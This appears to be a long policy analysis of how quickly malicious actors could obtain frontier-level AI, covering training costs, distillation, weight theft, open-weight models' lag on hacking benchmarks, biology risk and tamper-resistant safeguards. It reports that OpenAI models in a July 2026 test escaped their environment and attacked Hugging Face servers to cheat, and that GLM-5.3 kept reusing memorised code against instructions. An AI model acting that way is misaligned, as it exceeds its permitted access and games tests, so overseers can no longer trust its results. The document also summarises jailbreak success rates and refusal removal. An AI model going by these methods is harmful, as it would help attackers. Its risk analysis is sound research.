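Companies rarely disclose what a model cost to train. Anthropic said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, cost a few tens of millions of dollars, according to a note that Willison (2025) published. Outsiders more often estimate how many operations the training took. The highest estimate in Our World in Data, which uses a database kept by the research group Epoch AI, is about 9.4 × 10^26 operations, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The number of operations used to train notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010. About half of these models have no estimate, including many of the newest leading ones.

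Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 that it had been using less computing power than people thought. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) gives the company's record of how well its models predict text after the first stage of training. According to *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (Radar Digital, 2026), Kaplan also stated that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that set new records, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. He credited better algorithms. backslashN (2026) reports in *backslashN's Shortform* that the total includes the later stages of training, and quotes Anthropic as saying that many models used "considerably less".

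If a data-centre chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, 10^26 operations take about 70 million chip-hours and cost about $140 million. A company with newer chips or a bulk discount would pay less.

The final training run is only part of the cost of developing a capable model. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. That money pays for experiments and serving customers as well as training. Someone who copies a finished model doesn't have to pay for the experiments that failed.

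Kaplan's statement makes it harder to rely on chips as a bottleneck. 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, said a legal threshold of 10^26 operations could miss some capable models. Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 since June. backslashN thinks the news undermines proposals for international agreements that depend on monitoring large clusters, because a smaller, unmonitored cluster might be enough to train a capable model. Vladimir Nesov replied that this depends on how much computing power the dangerous abilities need. The statement covers only "most" Claude models, so Mythos and Fable may have used more. He guesses that Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 operations and that someone with the better methods of 2026 would still need about 10^26 to match it.

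### How long a smaller budget has to wait

Suppose a model costs C to train today, an actor has a budget of B, and the cost of matching the model falls k-fold every year. After t years the cost is C / k^t. The actor can afford it when this equals B, so k^t = C/B, and taking logarithms gives

t = ln(C/B) / ln(k)

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives a central estimate of 6 for k. It uses results from 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single scale of ability. The paper measures how much ability increases with computing power within three generations of Meta's Llama models, where the training method stayed the same and only the amount of computing power changed. It then calculates how much of the leading models' yearly improvement computing power alone doesn't explain. That remainder was equivalent to a roughly sixfold fall each year in the number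 of operations needed for the same ability.

With k = 6, an actor with a hundredth of the original budget waits about 2.6 years, and one with a thousandth waits about 3.9 years. The table applies the formula to a model that cost $100 million. It uses the budgets for one operation from RAND's scale of attackers where they fit.

| Budget | Gap (C/B) | Wait if k = 3 | Wait if k = 6 | Wait if k = 9 |
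|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million (many state-sponsored groups) | 10 | 2.1 years | 1.3 years | 1.0 years |
| $1 million (well-known criminal and terrorist groups) | 100 | 4.2 years | 2.6 years | 2.1 years |
| $100,000 | 1,000 | 6.3 years | 3.9 years | 3.1 years |
| $10,000 (individual professional hackers) | 10,000 | 8.4 years | 5.1 years | 4.2 years |

The value of k is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues got results from 1 to 50 using the three Llama generations. If k is 1, the cost never falls, and if it is 50, the hundredfold gap closes in 14 months. Their central estimate rose to 9 when they chose the leading models in a different way. Other estimates are lower. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three that come to between about 3 and 4. The American think tank CNAS projects that the cost of a given ability will fall a thousandfold in five years, which also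 gives a k of about 4 but includes the effect of cheaper chips.

Ho and colleagues measure training in operations rather than dollars. If chips also double their operations per dollar every two years, as Pilz and colleagues found for the years up to 2021, the cost of training falls about 8.5-fold a year and the hundredfold gap closes in 2.2 years. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) gives a much-quoted figure of 13-fold a year, but that is the fall in the price of running a model to get a given score. This fall makes a downloaded model cheaper to use but doesn't make a new one cheaper to train.

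The formula also assumes that the actor can get everything besides money:

- **Methods.** The best algorithms have to spread. McCandlish says Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its rivals, so some of them evidently have not. An actor whose methods are a year out of date waits about a year longer.
- **Staff and data.** Pilz and colleagues stress that large training runs are difficult engineering, and that access to chips does not guarantee a good model.
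- **Chips.** A million dollars would rent about 700 chips for a month at $2 an hour, and the company renting them out may ask who the customer is. Larger buyers can smuggle. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cites trade data suggesting that $3 billion worth of chips reached China illegally through Malaysia.

Meanwhile, the leading developers keep training with more computing power. If the next dangerous ability appears a year later in a model trained with 4.3 times the computing power, an actor who started with a hundredfold gap faces a 430-fold one and waits 3.4 years for that ability instead of 2.6. An actor with a fixed amount of computing power falls further behind every year but still gains abilities that were once out of reach.

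### Who would bother to train

If open-weight models catch up in four to seven months, as AISI found for hacking, a criminal group with $1 million would reach the same level about two years sooner by waiting for a free download than by training its own model.

Rearranging the formula gives the budget at which training becomes worthwhile. To match a model within t years, an actor needs 1/k^t of the model's original cost. With k = 6, an actor trying to match it before an open-weight model does needs 55% of that cost if the open-weight model arrives after four months, and 35% if it arrives after seven. For a $100 million model, that is $35 million to $55 million. On RAND's scale, only the most capable states spend that much on one operation. Even with k = 50, the top of the range, the actor would need $10 million to $27 million.

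These numbers help explain why investigators keep finding other companies' models behind criminal chatbots. If every developer stopped releasing the weights of strong models, a group with $1 million would have to wait years instead of months for a capable model, unless it could copy or steal one. That is a better argument for common controls on weights than critics of nonproliferation usually acknowledge. But it is weakened because weights that are already public would remain available, and an actor could build on them instead of starting from nothing.

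Malicious actors may be able to improve a downloaded model considerably. Developers first train a model to predict text, then improve it with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and learns from the results. Radar Digital reports that Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text but scored 130, 133 and 140 on its index of ability. Someone with a downloaded model gets the first stage for free and could concentrate on the second, perhaps for a single skill such as finding flaws in software. This can still take a lot of computing power, and Ho and colleagues' estimate is a poor guide to the cost of training a specialist model because it concerns general ability.

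An actor might also train a model despite the cost because it expects open releases to end. A government might do so because it doesn't trust foreign models, which could contain hidden behaviour. Neither reason applies to an extortionist who wants to earn money this year.

### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's answers, is cheaper than training from scratch. If the answers include the steps of a solution, the weaker model can learn to solve similar problems.

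Distillation doesn't copy the original model's classifiers or account checks, and it need not copy its refusals. The new model could learn to refuse from examples of refusals, but the distiller can delete these before training. The original model's refusals do keep some harmful material out of the examples. This helps more with virology, where the dangerous knowledge is specialised, than with hacking, where an attacker can learn a lot from answers to ordinary programming questions.

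In the waiting-time formula, any method that divides the cost by d shortens the wait by ln(d) / ln(k) years. If distillation made training ten times cheaper, the wait would be about 1.3 years shorter with k = 6. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* points out that counts of training operations often leave out distillation, so a distilled model can be more capable than its recorded computing power suggests. Ho and colleagues therefore excluded distilled models from their estimate.

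Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its models through 16 million exchanges over 24,000 accounts. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer might also reach. Distillation is hard to stop because the developer has to notice that many unremarkable accounts belong together.

The White House made a similar accusation in a memorandum of April 23, 2026. *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* (Lebovic, 2026) reports the memorandum's claim that covertly distilled models "do not replicate the full performance of the original" but let foreign companies sell products that appear comparable on some benchmarks, for much less money. If that is right, these models would be worse substitutes for the originals than their high scores suggest.

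Lebovic thinks this had recently stopped being true. He compared Anthropic's Opus 4.6 with GLM-5.1, which Z.ai is accused of distilling from it. Each model tried to find and exploit flaws in ten systems. One flaw let an attacker take over accounts at a large American bank. The flaws were not public, so neither model could have memorised them. GLM-5.1 did better than Opus 4.6 overall, but worse than the newer Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Ten systems is a small sample.

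A copy can surpass the original if its developer adds other data or further training. Z.ai may not have distilled Opus 4.6 at all, in which case the result is not evidence about distillation. Either way, copied answers alone do not explain GLM-5.1's skill.

After the July accusation against Moonshot, Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, wrote that distillation could not explain away the performance of Moonshot's Kimi K3, as Uren reports. OpenAI competes with Moonshot, so Ball had little reason to flatter it. Lambert also thinks people overstate the effect of distillation, and that it is becoming less important as training methods change.

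If Lambert is right that GLM-5.3 matches Mythos, its release date also suggests that Z.ai did not rely heavily on distilling a model of that class. GLM-5.3 came out in August, and before July the public had been able to use such a model, Fable 5, for only three days. Unless Z.ai had some other access, it had little time to collect answers, train on them and test the result. Distillation from older models could still have contributed.

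This dispute matters for safeguards. If Chinese developers owe most of their progress to distillation, closing fraudulent accounts would keep open-weight models further behind, and withholding a model would prevent anyone from copying it through its answers. If they can do most of the work themselves, both measures would delay those models less. The evidence favours the second view for the strongest Chinese companies. A criminal group that wanted to distil a model itself would depend much more on the original model's answers, because it lacks those companies' staff. But it has little reason to try when it can download the models they publish.

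### Stealing the weights

A thief gets the full-strength model immediately, without waiting for costs to fall. If the stolen model is the version that customers use, it will still refuse some requests until the thief fine-tunes the refusals away, but a helpful-only version is ready to use.

A model's weights are harder to steal because of their size. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. If the developer limits data leaving the servers that hold it to one megabyte a second, copying the model out would take more than 11 days, during which someone might notice. Training methods are much easier to steal, since an employee can remember them.

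RAND's 2024 study described 38 ways to steal a model's weights, from stolen passwords and bribed employees to tampered hardware. It proposed five levels of security, one for each group of attackers on its scale. Its advice included keeping the weights on a few closely monitored systems, giving fewer people access to them, watching for disloyal staff, and hiring outside experts to try to steal them. RAND thought keeping out the most capable states would take years more work and help from the government's security agencies.

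The best-known leaks involved people who had legitimate access. In early 2023, Meta began sharing its first Llama model with approved researchers, and about a week later somebody posted the weights online. In January 2024, an employee of a Mistral customer leaked a version of one of Mistral's models. Neither leak required hacking the developer. Giving trusted partners access through a hosted service is therefore much safer than giving them a copy of the model.

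Bengio and colleagues found no publicly confirmed theft as of December 2025, but this is only mildly reassuring. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so the developer may not notice the theft, and a company that does notice may prefer not to disclose it.

An incident in July 2026 showed that a developer's own models can get past its defences. During a test of their hacking skills with safeguards switched off, OpenAI's models broke out of their closed test environment and attacked Hugging Face to cheat on the test. International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (2026) reports that they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and also reached hundreds of stored secrets (usually passwords and access keys) inside OpenAI. A thief trying to reach a model's weights would look for such secrets, and a criminal with a comparable model could deliberately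 use it to attack a developer.

The value of stealing a model depends on how soon others can match it. If an open-weight model will do so in six months, the thief gets a head start of six months at most. That could be very valuable to a state that wants to get into a rival's networks before anyone repairs them. A criminal group would have to breach one of the best-defended targets in the industry for something it could soon download, although it might sell the model in the meantime. The worst outcome for defenders is that the thief publishes the weights, because every attacker then gets the model and the adaptation buffer ends immediately.

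Better algorithms now account for much of the progress, so stealing methods may be worth more than stealing a model. Stolen methods help with every later model, while a stolen model stays as it was when it was taken. With k = 6, a thief who gets the methods a year before they would have spread cuts the cost of training to about a sixth. A rival state with its own chips and engineers could gain more from that than from a stolen model. A group with $1 million could afford to train a capable model after 1.6 years instead of 2.6, but that is still much longer than it would wait for someone to publish an equivalent one.

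## How soon models without safeguards match the restricted ones

If most malicious actors wait for somebody else to publish a capable model, the protection gained by restricting other models depends on how long they have to wait. Testers estimate this lag by giving the same tasks to an open-weight model and a series of older hosted models. They then find the hosted model that performed about equally well and count the months between the two releases. For hacking, the estimates from 2026 mostly fall between four and seven months, but there is much less evidence for biology.

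### Britain's tests in July 2026

AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, the two open-weight models it thought most likely to be the best at hacking. It began with 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, attacking a website or breaking weak encryption. Eighteen needed only a general technical background, 25 needed one to three years of security experience, 19 three to ten years, and eight more than ten. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per attempt.

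GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. This held at all four levels of difficulty. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

AISI also tested the models on cyber ranges, simulated networks with flaws built into them. One range, called The Last Ones, has about 20 machines and requires a 32-step attack, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network, so the range does not test whether it could break in. Over ten runs of up to 100 million tokens, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. It kept up with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had never been among the best models at hacking.

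AISI puts less weight on the ranges because it has only a few of them. When a model stalls on one, it is also hard to tell whether the model lacks the hacking skill for the next step or has lost track of a long task.

The open-weight models were much cheaper to use. On tasks that Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 both always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. At the developers' advertised prices, a full run on a range cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could therefore buy about 70 runs of DeepSeek V4-Pro for the price of one run of Opus. The extra runs help only if the cheaper model sometimes gets past the step where it usually fails, but a comparison at equal cost would probably show a shorter lag.

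In AISI's internal tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025, the lag had been six to ten months. Both sets of figures have limits. The simulated networks had no defenders or security software, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. AISI made no special effort to improve the open-weight models' performance, so it may have slightly underestimated them. It also warned that the July result did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April.

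The lag for attackers is shortest on the day an open-weight model comes out, and it grows until a better one is released. DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind at release. If no better open-weight model came out before GLM-5.2, the lag on the short tasks had grown to nearly seven months by mid-June, then fell to four when GLM-5.2 came out.

### What four months can hide

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) reached a similar estimate by a different method, borrowed from school examinations. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and sets the chance that the model completes the task at

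1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI then finds the values of θ and δ that best fit the results of many models on many tests. It reports ability on a scale where 400 more points multiply the odds of success by ten. If one model has a 20% chance of succeeding at a task (odds of 1 to 4), a model 400 points higher has odds of 10 to 4, or about 71%. On this scale, GLM-5.2's hacking ability was close to that of Opus 4.6, which is four months older. Its overall ability was close to that of GPT-5.2, which is six months older.

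The individual scores look worse for GLM-5.2 than "four months behind" might suggest:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench: build exploits for 41 flaws in the engine that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser | 21.4% | 38.1% | 40.7% | 57.2% |
| CTF-Archive: solve difficult security puzzles | 39.3% | 48.4% | 70.5% | 65.6% |
| PortBench: rewrite programs in another programming language | 41.7% | 60.7% | 78.0% | 80.1% |

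Mythos Preview scored more than two and a half times as high as GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench, even though Anthropic had announced it two months before GLM-5.2 came out. A lag in months measures how long ago the best hosted models were at a certain level, but not how much they have improved since, and they improved a lot between February and April. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reports that by May a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, while GLM-5.2 typically stalls about a third of the way through.

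PortBench is a private test, so developers cannot have trained their models on its questions. CAISI found GLM-5.2 significantly weaker on it than even Opus 4.6. The gap between GLM-5.2 and Mythos Preview was much smaller on SWE-Bench Verified, a well-known public programming test, than on PortBench. GLM-5.2 scored 75.3% on SWE-Bench Verified and Mythos Preview scored 89.6%. Public tests may therefore overstate the ability of open-weight models, although scores near the top of a scale are bound to be close together.

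CAISI compared abilities using versions of the American models with their outer safeguards switched off. It tested GLM-5.2's own safeguards separately. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious requests, but it never refused any of ten exploit-building tasks. Someone who leaves out the criminal purpose therefore does not need to remove the model's refusals first.

### Kimi K3 fell short

In July, Moonshot's Kimi K3 seemed to have nearly caught up with the leading American models in general ability. The British and American institutes jointly tested its hacking ability before its weights were public. NIST, the US standards agency that CAISI belongs to, compares Kimi K3 with other models on ExploitBench in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reports an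 overall score of 32.2% for Kimi K3, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models.

The difference was largest at the last step of an exploit, arbitrary code execution, where the attacker can run any program on the victim's machine. According to NIST, Kimi K3 did not achieve this on any of the 41 flaws, while the most capable models succeeded on an average of 20. In May, Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had succeeded on 21 of the 41, and that only one other model had succeeded at all, twice, with special software around it.

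The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why a model could be strong in general but weak at exploits, since Anthropic's classifiers would keep most answers about advanced hacking out of the training examples. If so, the weakness would last only until a developer found another way to teach the skill, which Z.ai did within weeks.

### Z.ai's two-week delay

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14, 2026. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company considered the model so good at finding and exploiting flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks to test the model and strengthen its safeguards. Meanwhile, selected security partners could use it in controlled environments. KrASIA reports that Z.ai limited the most sensitive functions to these partners and verified users, under a programme called "trusted access".

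The improvement came entirely from further training of GLM-5.2. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* explains that Z.ai used reinforcement learning on a larger and more varied set of simulated workspaces, many of them built by AI agents, and rewarded the model for finding security flaws, among other things. Z.ai wanted the model to get better at finding flaws, but its skill at exploiting them grew more than the company intended. In Z.ai's tests, the ExploitBench score rose from 24.4% for GLM-5.2 to 54.4% for GLM-5.3. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) reports that Japan's AI Safety Institute later found GLM-5.3's ability to develop exploits to be more than double its predecessor's.

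Z.ai presented the release as a way to help defenders. It said its models had found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high in severity, and it offered to scan open-source projects. According to Axios, it also acknowledged that it could not control how people modified or used the model once the weights were public.

This was a staged release like GPT-2's, but over weeks instead of months. Z.ai's decision is some evidence that a Chinese developer will hold back a dangerous model without being ordered to. But the two-week delay lengthened the gap between Mythos Preview and an open-weight model of similar skill by only about a tenth, and the safeguards Z.ai strengthened in that time turned out to be weak.

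### How close GLM-5.3 came

Anthropic published its own tests of GLM-5.3 on September 29. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) concluded that the model, like Mythos Preview, could build complete exploits by itself. In 410 attempts to exploit flaws in browser software, GLM-5.3 succeeded 50 times and Mythos Preview 56 times (figures also given in Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*), a difference that chance alone could easily produce. Both models did worse on a second test, where GLM-5.3 succeeded 4% of the time and Mythos Preview 6%.

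Fasano and colleagues also simulated misuse of GLM-5.3, using simple methods to get around its safeguards. These methods worked in 64% to 100% of cases, depending on the test, but never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in these results because it sells hosted models that compete with Z.ai's. Its decision to withhold Mythos Preview as too dangerous to sell also looks wiser if such models are dangerous and the head start was real. The comparison of safeguards deserves the most caution, because Anthropic chose the attacks and knows its own defences well. The finding that Z.ai's free model nearly matches Mythos Preview in ability is easier to believe, because announcing such a result does not usually win a company customers.

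Other testers agree with much of it. Fasano and colleagues note that on September 17 CAISI had assessed GLM-5.3 as the most capable open-weight model at hacking. In October the security company Irregular gave the model 13 attack scenarios based on real incidents. The model had to choose a route, carry out steps that depended on one another, and recover from mistakes. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model refused none of the scenarios and completed three at least once, Irregular's best result for an open-weight model.

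Irregular was less impressed than Anthropic by how close GLM-5.3 came to the best hosted models. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) says it still trailed them. Irregular had seen the same kind of progress begin in hosted models with GPT-5.2, eight months before GLM-5.3. Anthropic tested writing an exploit for a known flaw, which is one step of an attack, while Irregular's scenarios require many steps in a row. Anthropic also compared GLM-5.3 with a model from April, and by October the leading hosted models were newer and stronger.

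The lag depends heavily on the task, according to Z.ai's own figures. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find known flaws in a program's code, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% and Mythos 5 scored 83.8%. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 scored only 54.4%, while Mythos 5 scored 78.0%. Baptista and Chen report that in a timed test of building attacks, GLM-5.3 completed 105 tasks in two hours and Mythos 5 completed 181. In six hours they completed 130 and 247, so the extra time helped Mythos 5 much more. The older GLM-5.2 had already come close to Anthropic's restricted model when the security company Semgrep tested how well models find flaws, according to Sivesind (2026), in *Alert*.

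Scores for finding flaws may overstate a model's skill, however. Irregular hid new flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined, the model used code it remembered from training to notice what had changed. It kept doing this in separate tests where the instructions forbade it to write out remembered code. An attacker can use such memory against popular open-source software, but not against a company's private code. Irregular has seen the same behavior in hosted models, so it casts more doubt on the absolute scores than on the comparison between models.

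The lag after Mythos Preview could have been much longer. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Ho, 2026), a review of public evidence published by Epoch AI, found that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting flaws. If open-weight models had stayed four to seven months behind that trend, they would have needed 11 to 14 months to match Mythos Preview. By Anthropic's measure, GLM-5.3 matched it in less than five months.

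When Fable 5's classifiers detect hacking, a weaker model, Opus 4.8, takes over. Anthropic says that Fable 5 therefore performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on hacking tasks. Opus 4.8 scored 38.1% on ExploitBench in CAISI's tests, well below the 54.4% that Z.ai reported for GLM-5.3. The two set-ups differ, but GLM-5.2 scored only three points higher in Z.ai's tests than in CAISI's, which is too little to explain the 16-point gap. An ordinary customer who cannot get around Fable 5's safeguards would therefore do better at building exploits with GLM-5.3.

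### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the models ahead of it

Moonshot caught up in the autumn with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it announced in late October, promising the weights by November 4. Its launch post describes the model as Kimi K3 with much more reinforcement learning, across hundreds of kinds of task. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, noticed in the announcement that Moonshot had taken the unusual step of measuring the model's ability to write working exploits and reducing it before releasing the weights.

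AISI then tested the model on three new ranges with stronger security than the old ones. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on December 8, AISI calls it the first open-weight model at this level. Martin (2026) reports in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* that on a small company network called Doing Life, Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. On a harder version, Kimi K3.1 Pro succeeded once and Mythos 5 came close. Each success cost about $42. The results show that the two models are roughly equal, but there were too few attempts to show that Kimi K3.1 Pro is better.

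AISI did not have to jailbreak or modify the model, which refused nothing. Moonshot may still have reduced the model's skill at writing exploits, because the ranges mostly test moving through a network and using flaws already in it. A model can be good at that without being able to write a new exploit for a browser. The results suggest that weakening one skill leaves an attacker with plenty of others.

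Mythos 5 was four months old when Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, and about five months old when the weights came out. AISI concludes that the lag has "broadly held" since July. The estimates so far are:

| Open-weight model | What the testers compared | Hosted model it matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several, January to September 2025 | AISI's internal hacking tests | Leading models of the time | 6 to 10 months |
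| DeepSeek V4-Pro | AISI's short tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI's short tasks | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI's ranges | Opus 4.5 | Almost 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI's combined hacking tests | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI's tests of overall ability | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| GLM-5.3 | Browser exploits, in Fasano and colleagues | Mythos Preview | Almost 5 months |
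| Kimi K3.1 Pro | AISI's new ranges | Mythos 5 | 4 months, or 5 until the weights came out |

The table includes only models that matched a hosted model in some way. As Kimi K3 shows, a strong new open-weight model may still be far behind at hacking. The lags are also counted from the hosted model's announcement. Its developer had the model before then, so the lag from when anyone first had the ability is longer.

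Hosted models have moved ahead again. Neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 could complete Zero Energy, AISI's most difficult range, but Martin reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra did. If the lag stays the same, an open-weight model should complete it around the first half of 2027. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects that open-weight models will probably match today's best hosted models in 2027.

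### What a shorter lag costs

The earlier formula for attacks prevented can account for the lag. If substitutes are L months behind, an attacker's chance of success with a substitute (q) equals the chance with the best hosted model (p) L months ago. Suppose, for illustration, that p doubles every four months and is now 5%. With a lag of ten months, q is about 0.9%, and a safeguard that stops 90% of 1,000 attackers from using the hosted model prevents 37 successful attacks. With a lag of four months, q is 2.5%, and the same safeguard prevents 22 or 23.

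If p instead doubles every two months, a four-month lag puts q at 1.25%, and the safeguard prevents about 34. Rapid progress therefore makes a given lag more valuable, as it did when Mythos Preview appeared. It also means a more dangerous model reaches the public when the lag ends.

### Lambert's objections

Nathan Lambert agrees that GLM-5.3 is about as capable as Mythos, but he argues that the gap these numbers measure is not fixed, so nobody should treat it as a countdown. He also points out that weights alone do not give an attacker the computing power and tools needed for an attack.

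On the first point, the measurements support him. The lag shrank between 2025 and 2026, it differs between tasks, and it depends on what a few companies decide to train for. Z.ai more than doubled its model's score on one test in two months by rewarding the model for finding flaws. The lag could grow again if another company decides against such training, or if hosted models make another jump that is harder to copy. But a changeable lag is not reassuring in itself, because a hospital that plans its repairs around a six-month lag will be too late if the next one lasts three months.

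The second objection applies mainly to amateurs. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters, so at one byte each it takes up about 750 gigabytes, far more than a home computer can hold in memory. Eight data-centre chips of the kind Saxe had in mind for GLM-5.2 are enough. At $2 per chip an hour, they cost $384 a day, so a professional hacker with the $10,000 budget that RAND assumes could rent them for almost four weeks. Kimi K3.1 Pro would need two or three times as many chips, because the model it builds on has 2.8 trillion parameters. An attacker could avoid renting chips by paying a company that hosts the model, but that company might keep logs.

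Tools do not seem to be much of an obstacle either. CAISI ran its tests with a simple agent program that comes with Inspect, a testing framework anyone can download. The attacker still lacks a way into a real network and a way to stay unnoticed there. Lambert's objection is strongest on these two points, since none of the ranges test them against people trying to stop the attack.

### Biology

A lag of five months in hacking does not imply the same lag in helping people make biological weapons. AISI says that nobody should draw conclusions about other abilities from its results.

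The biology part of CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 measured the model's willingness to answer sensitive questions, not its skill. CAISI asked the questions with and without publicly known jailbreaks. GLM-5.2 answered more of them, and in more detail, than the American models did, but fewer than the other Chinese models. CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct, so a model that confidently gives a terrorist wrong instructions would do badly on this test even though it might be fairly harmless.

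Science exams give a rough measure of what a model knows. On FrontierScience, a set of difficult problems in physics, chemistry and biology, GLM-5.2 scored 74.5%, compared with 79.5% for Opus 4.8 and 83.0% for Mythos Preview. Each score has a margin of error of about three points, so the gap between GLM-5.2 and Mythos Preview is probably real, but much smaller than on ExploitBench. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions, all these models score above 90%, so the test no longer distinguishes them. Neither test measures whether a model could help someone who is stuck on a problem in the laboratory.

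Open-weight models may catch up more slowly in biology than in hacking. A model can practise hacking in a simulated network, where a program immediately checks whether the attack worked. Growing a virus takes days or weeks, and nobody can do it thousands of times inside a computer. GLM-5.3's results fit this explanation. Its ExploitBench score more than doubled, but its GPQA Diamond score was 91.7%, almost the same as the 91.4% CAISI measured for GLM-5.2. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* also reports that its general factual knowledge is well below that of other top models. Data filtering also suits biology better than hacking.

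However, a model that isn't the best may still give a terrorist enough expert advice. Anthropic thinks Mythos 5 without its safeguards could "significantly uplift" well-resourced attackers, apparently with chemical or biological weapons. Kimi K3.1 Pro has since matched Mythos 5 on AISI's ranges, but that comparison covered only hacking.

The six-month lag that CAISI found in overall ability is probably a slightly better first guess for biology than the four-month lag it found in hacking. Errors in the biology estimate will also be harder to correct, because AISI can test a new model on a simulated network within weeks, at about $42 for each successful attack, while a trial that measures how much a model helps people in a real laboratory takes far longer. An open-weight model could reach a dangerous level of ability in biology, and be on thousands of computers, before anyone has measured that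 ability.

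## Whether safeguards can last in weights that anyone can download

Even if open-weight models keep matching hosted ones within months, developers could limit the harm by publishing weights whose safeguards survive tampering. Refusal training does not survive tampering. Removing dangerous material from the training data lasts much longer, at least for biology, but someone with suitable data can still put the knowledge back. On the small models that researchers have tested, this costs less than $100 in computing.

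### Declining to answer and not knowing

A model may fail to help someone grow a pathogen because its developer trained it to refuse, or because it never learned the relevant biology. Users see little difference, but refusals are easy to remove for someone who can alter the weights, because they only have to change the model's behaviour, whereas a model that lacks the knowledge has to be taught it.

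To find out how much ability refusals conceal, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, compared models from two open-weight families before and after removing their safeguards. Meta's Llama-3 models ranged from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 billion to 72 billion. The researchers gave each model a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological weapons, chemical weapons and hacking. Separately, they asked openly dangerous questions and counted how often the model complied. They then multiplied the two results:

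effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance rate

For example, a model that gets 80% of the test right but complies with only 5% of dangerous requests scores 0.04. If it complies with 95%, it scores 0.76.

On the biology questions, accuracy rose from about 55% for the smallest Llama model to about 85% for the largest. Removing the safeguards barely changed accuracy, but it raised compliance from under 5% in most models to as much as 95%. In both families, removal increased dangerous capability more in larger models. With safeguards in place, all but one of the Llama models scored below 0.05, so testing only the released versions would have made the largest model look about as safe as the smallest.

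The score is a rough measure because the multiple-choice questions are harmless in themselves, and a model may do worse on dangerous ones. Neither family had safeguards designed to resist tampering, so a more careful developer might do better.

### Erasing knowledge after training

Some researchers have tried to remove the knowledge a model would need to answer harmful requests, rather than rely on it to refuse. Unlearning methods train a finished model to lose chosen knowledge. Tamper-resistant training also simulates attempts to restore that knowledge, so that the model learns to withstand them. Most of these defences have failed in independent tests, including those in *TamperBench* (2026), which covered 21 open-weight models and nine kinds of tampering.

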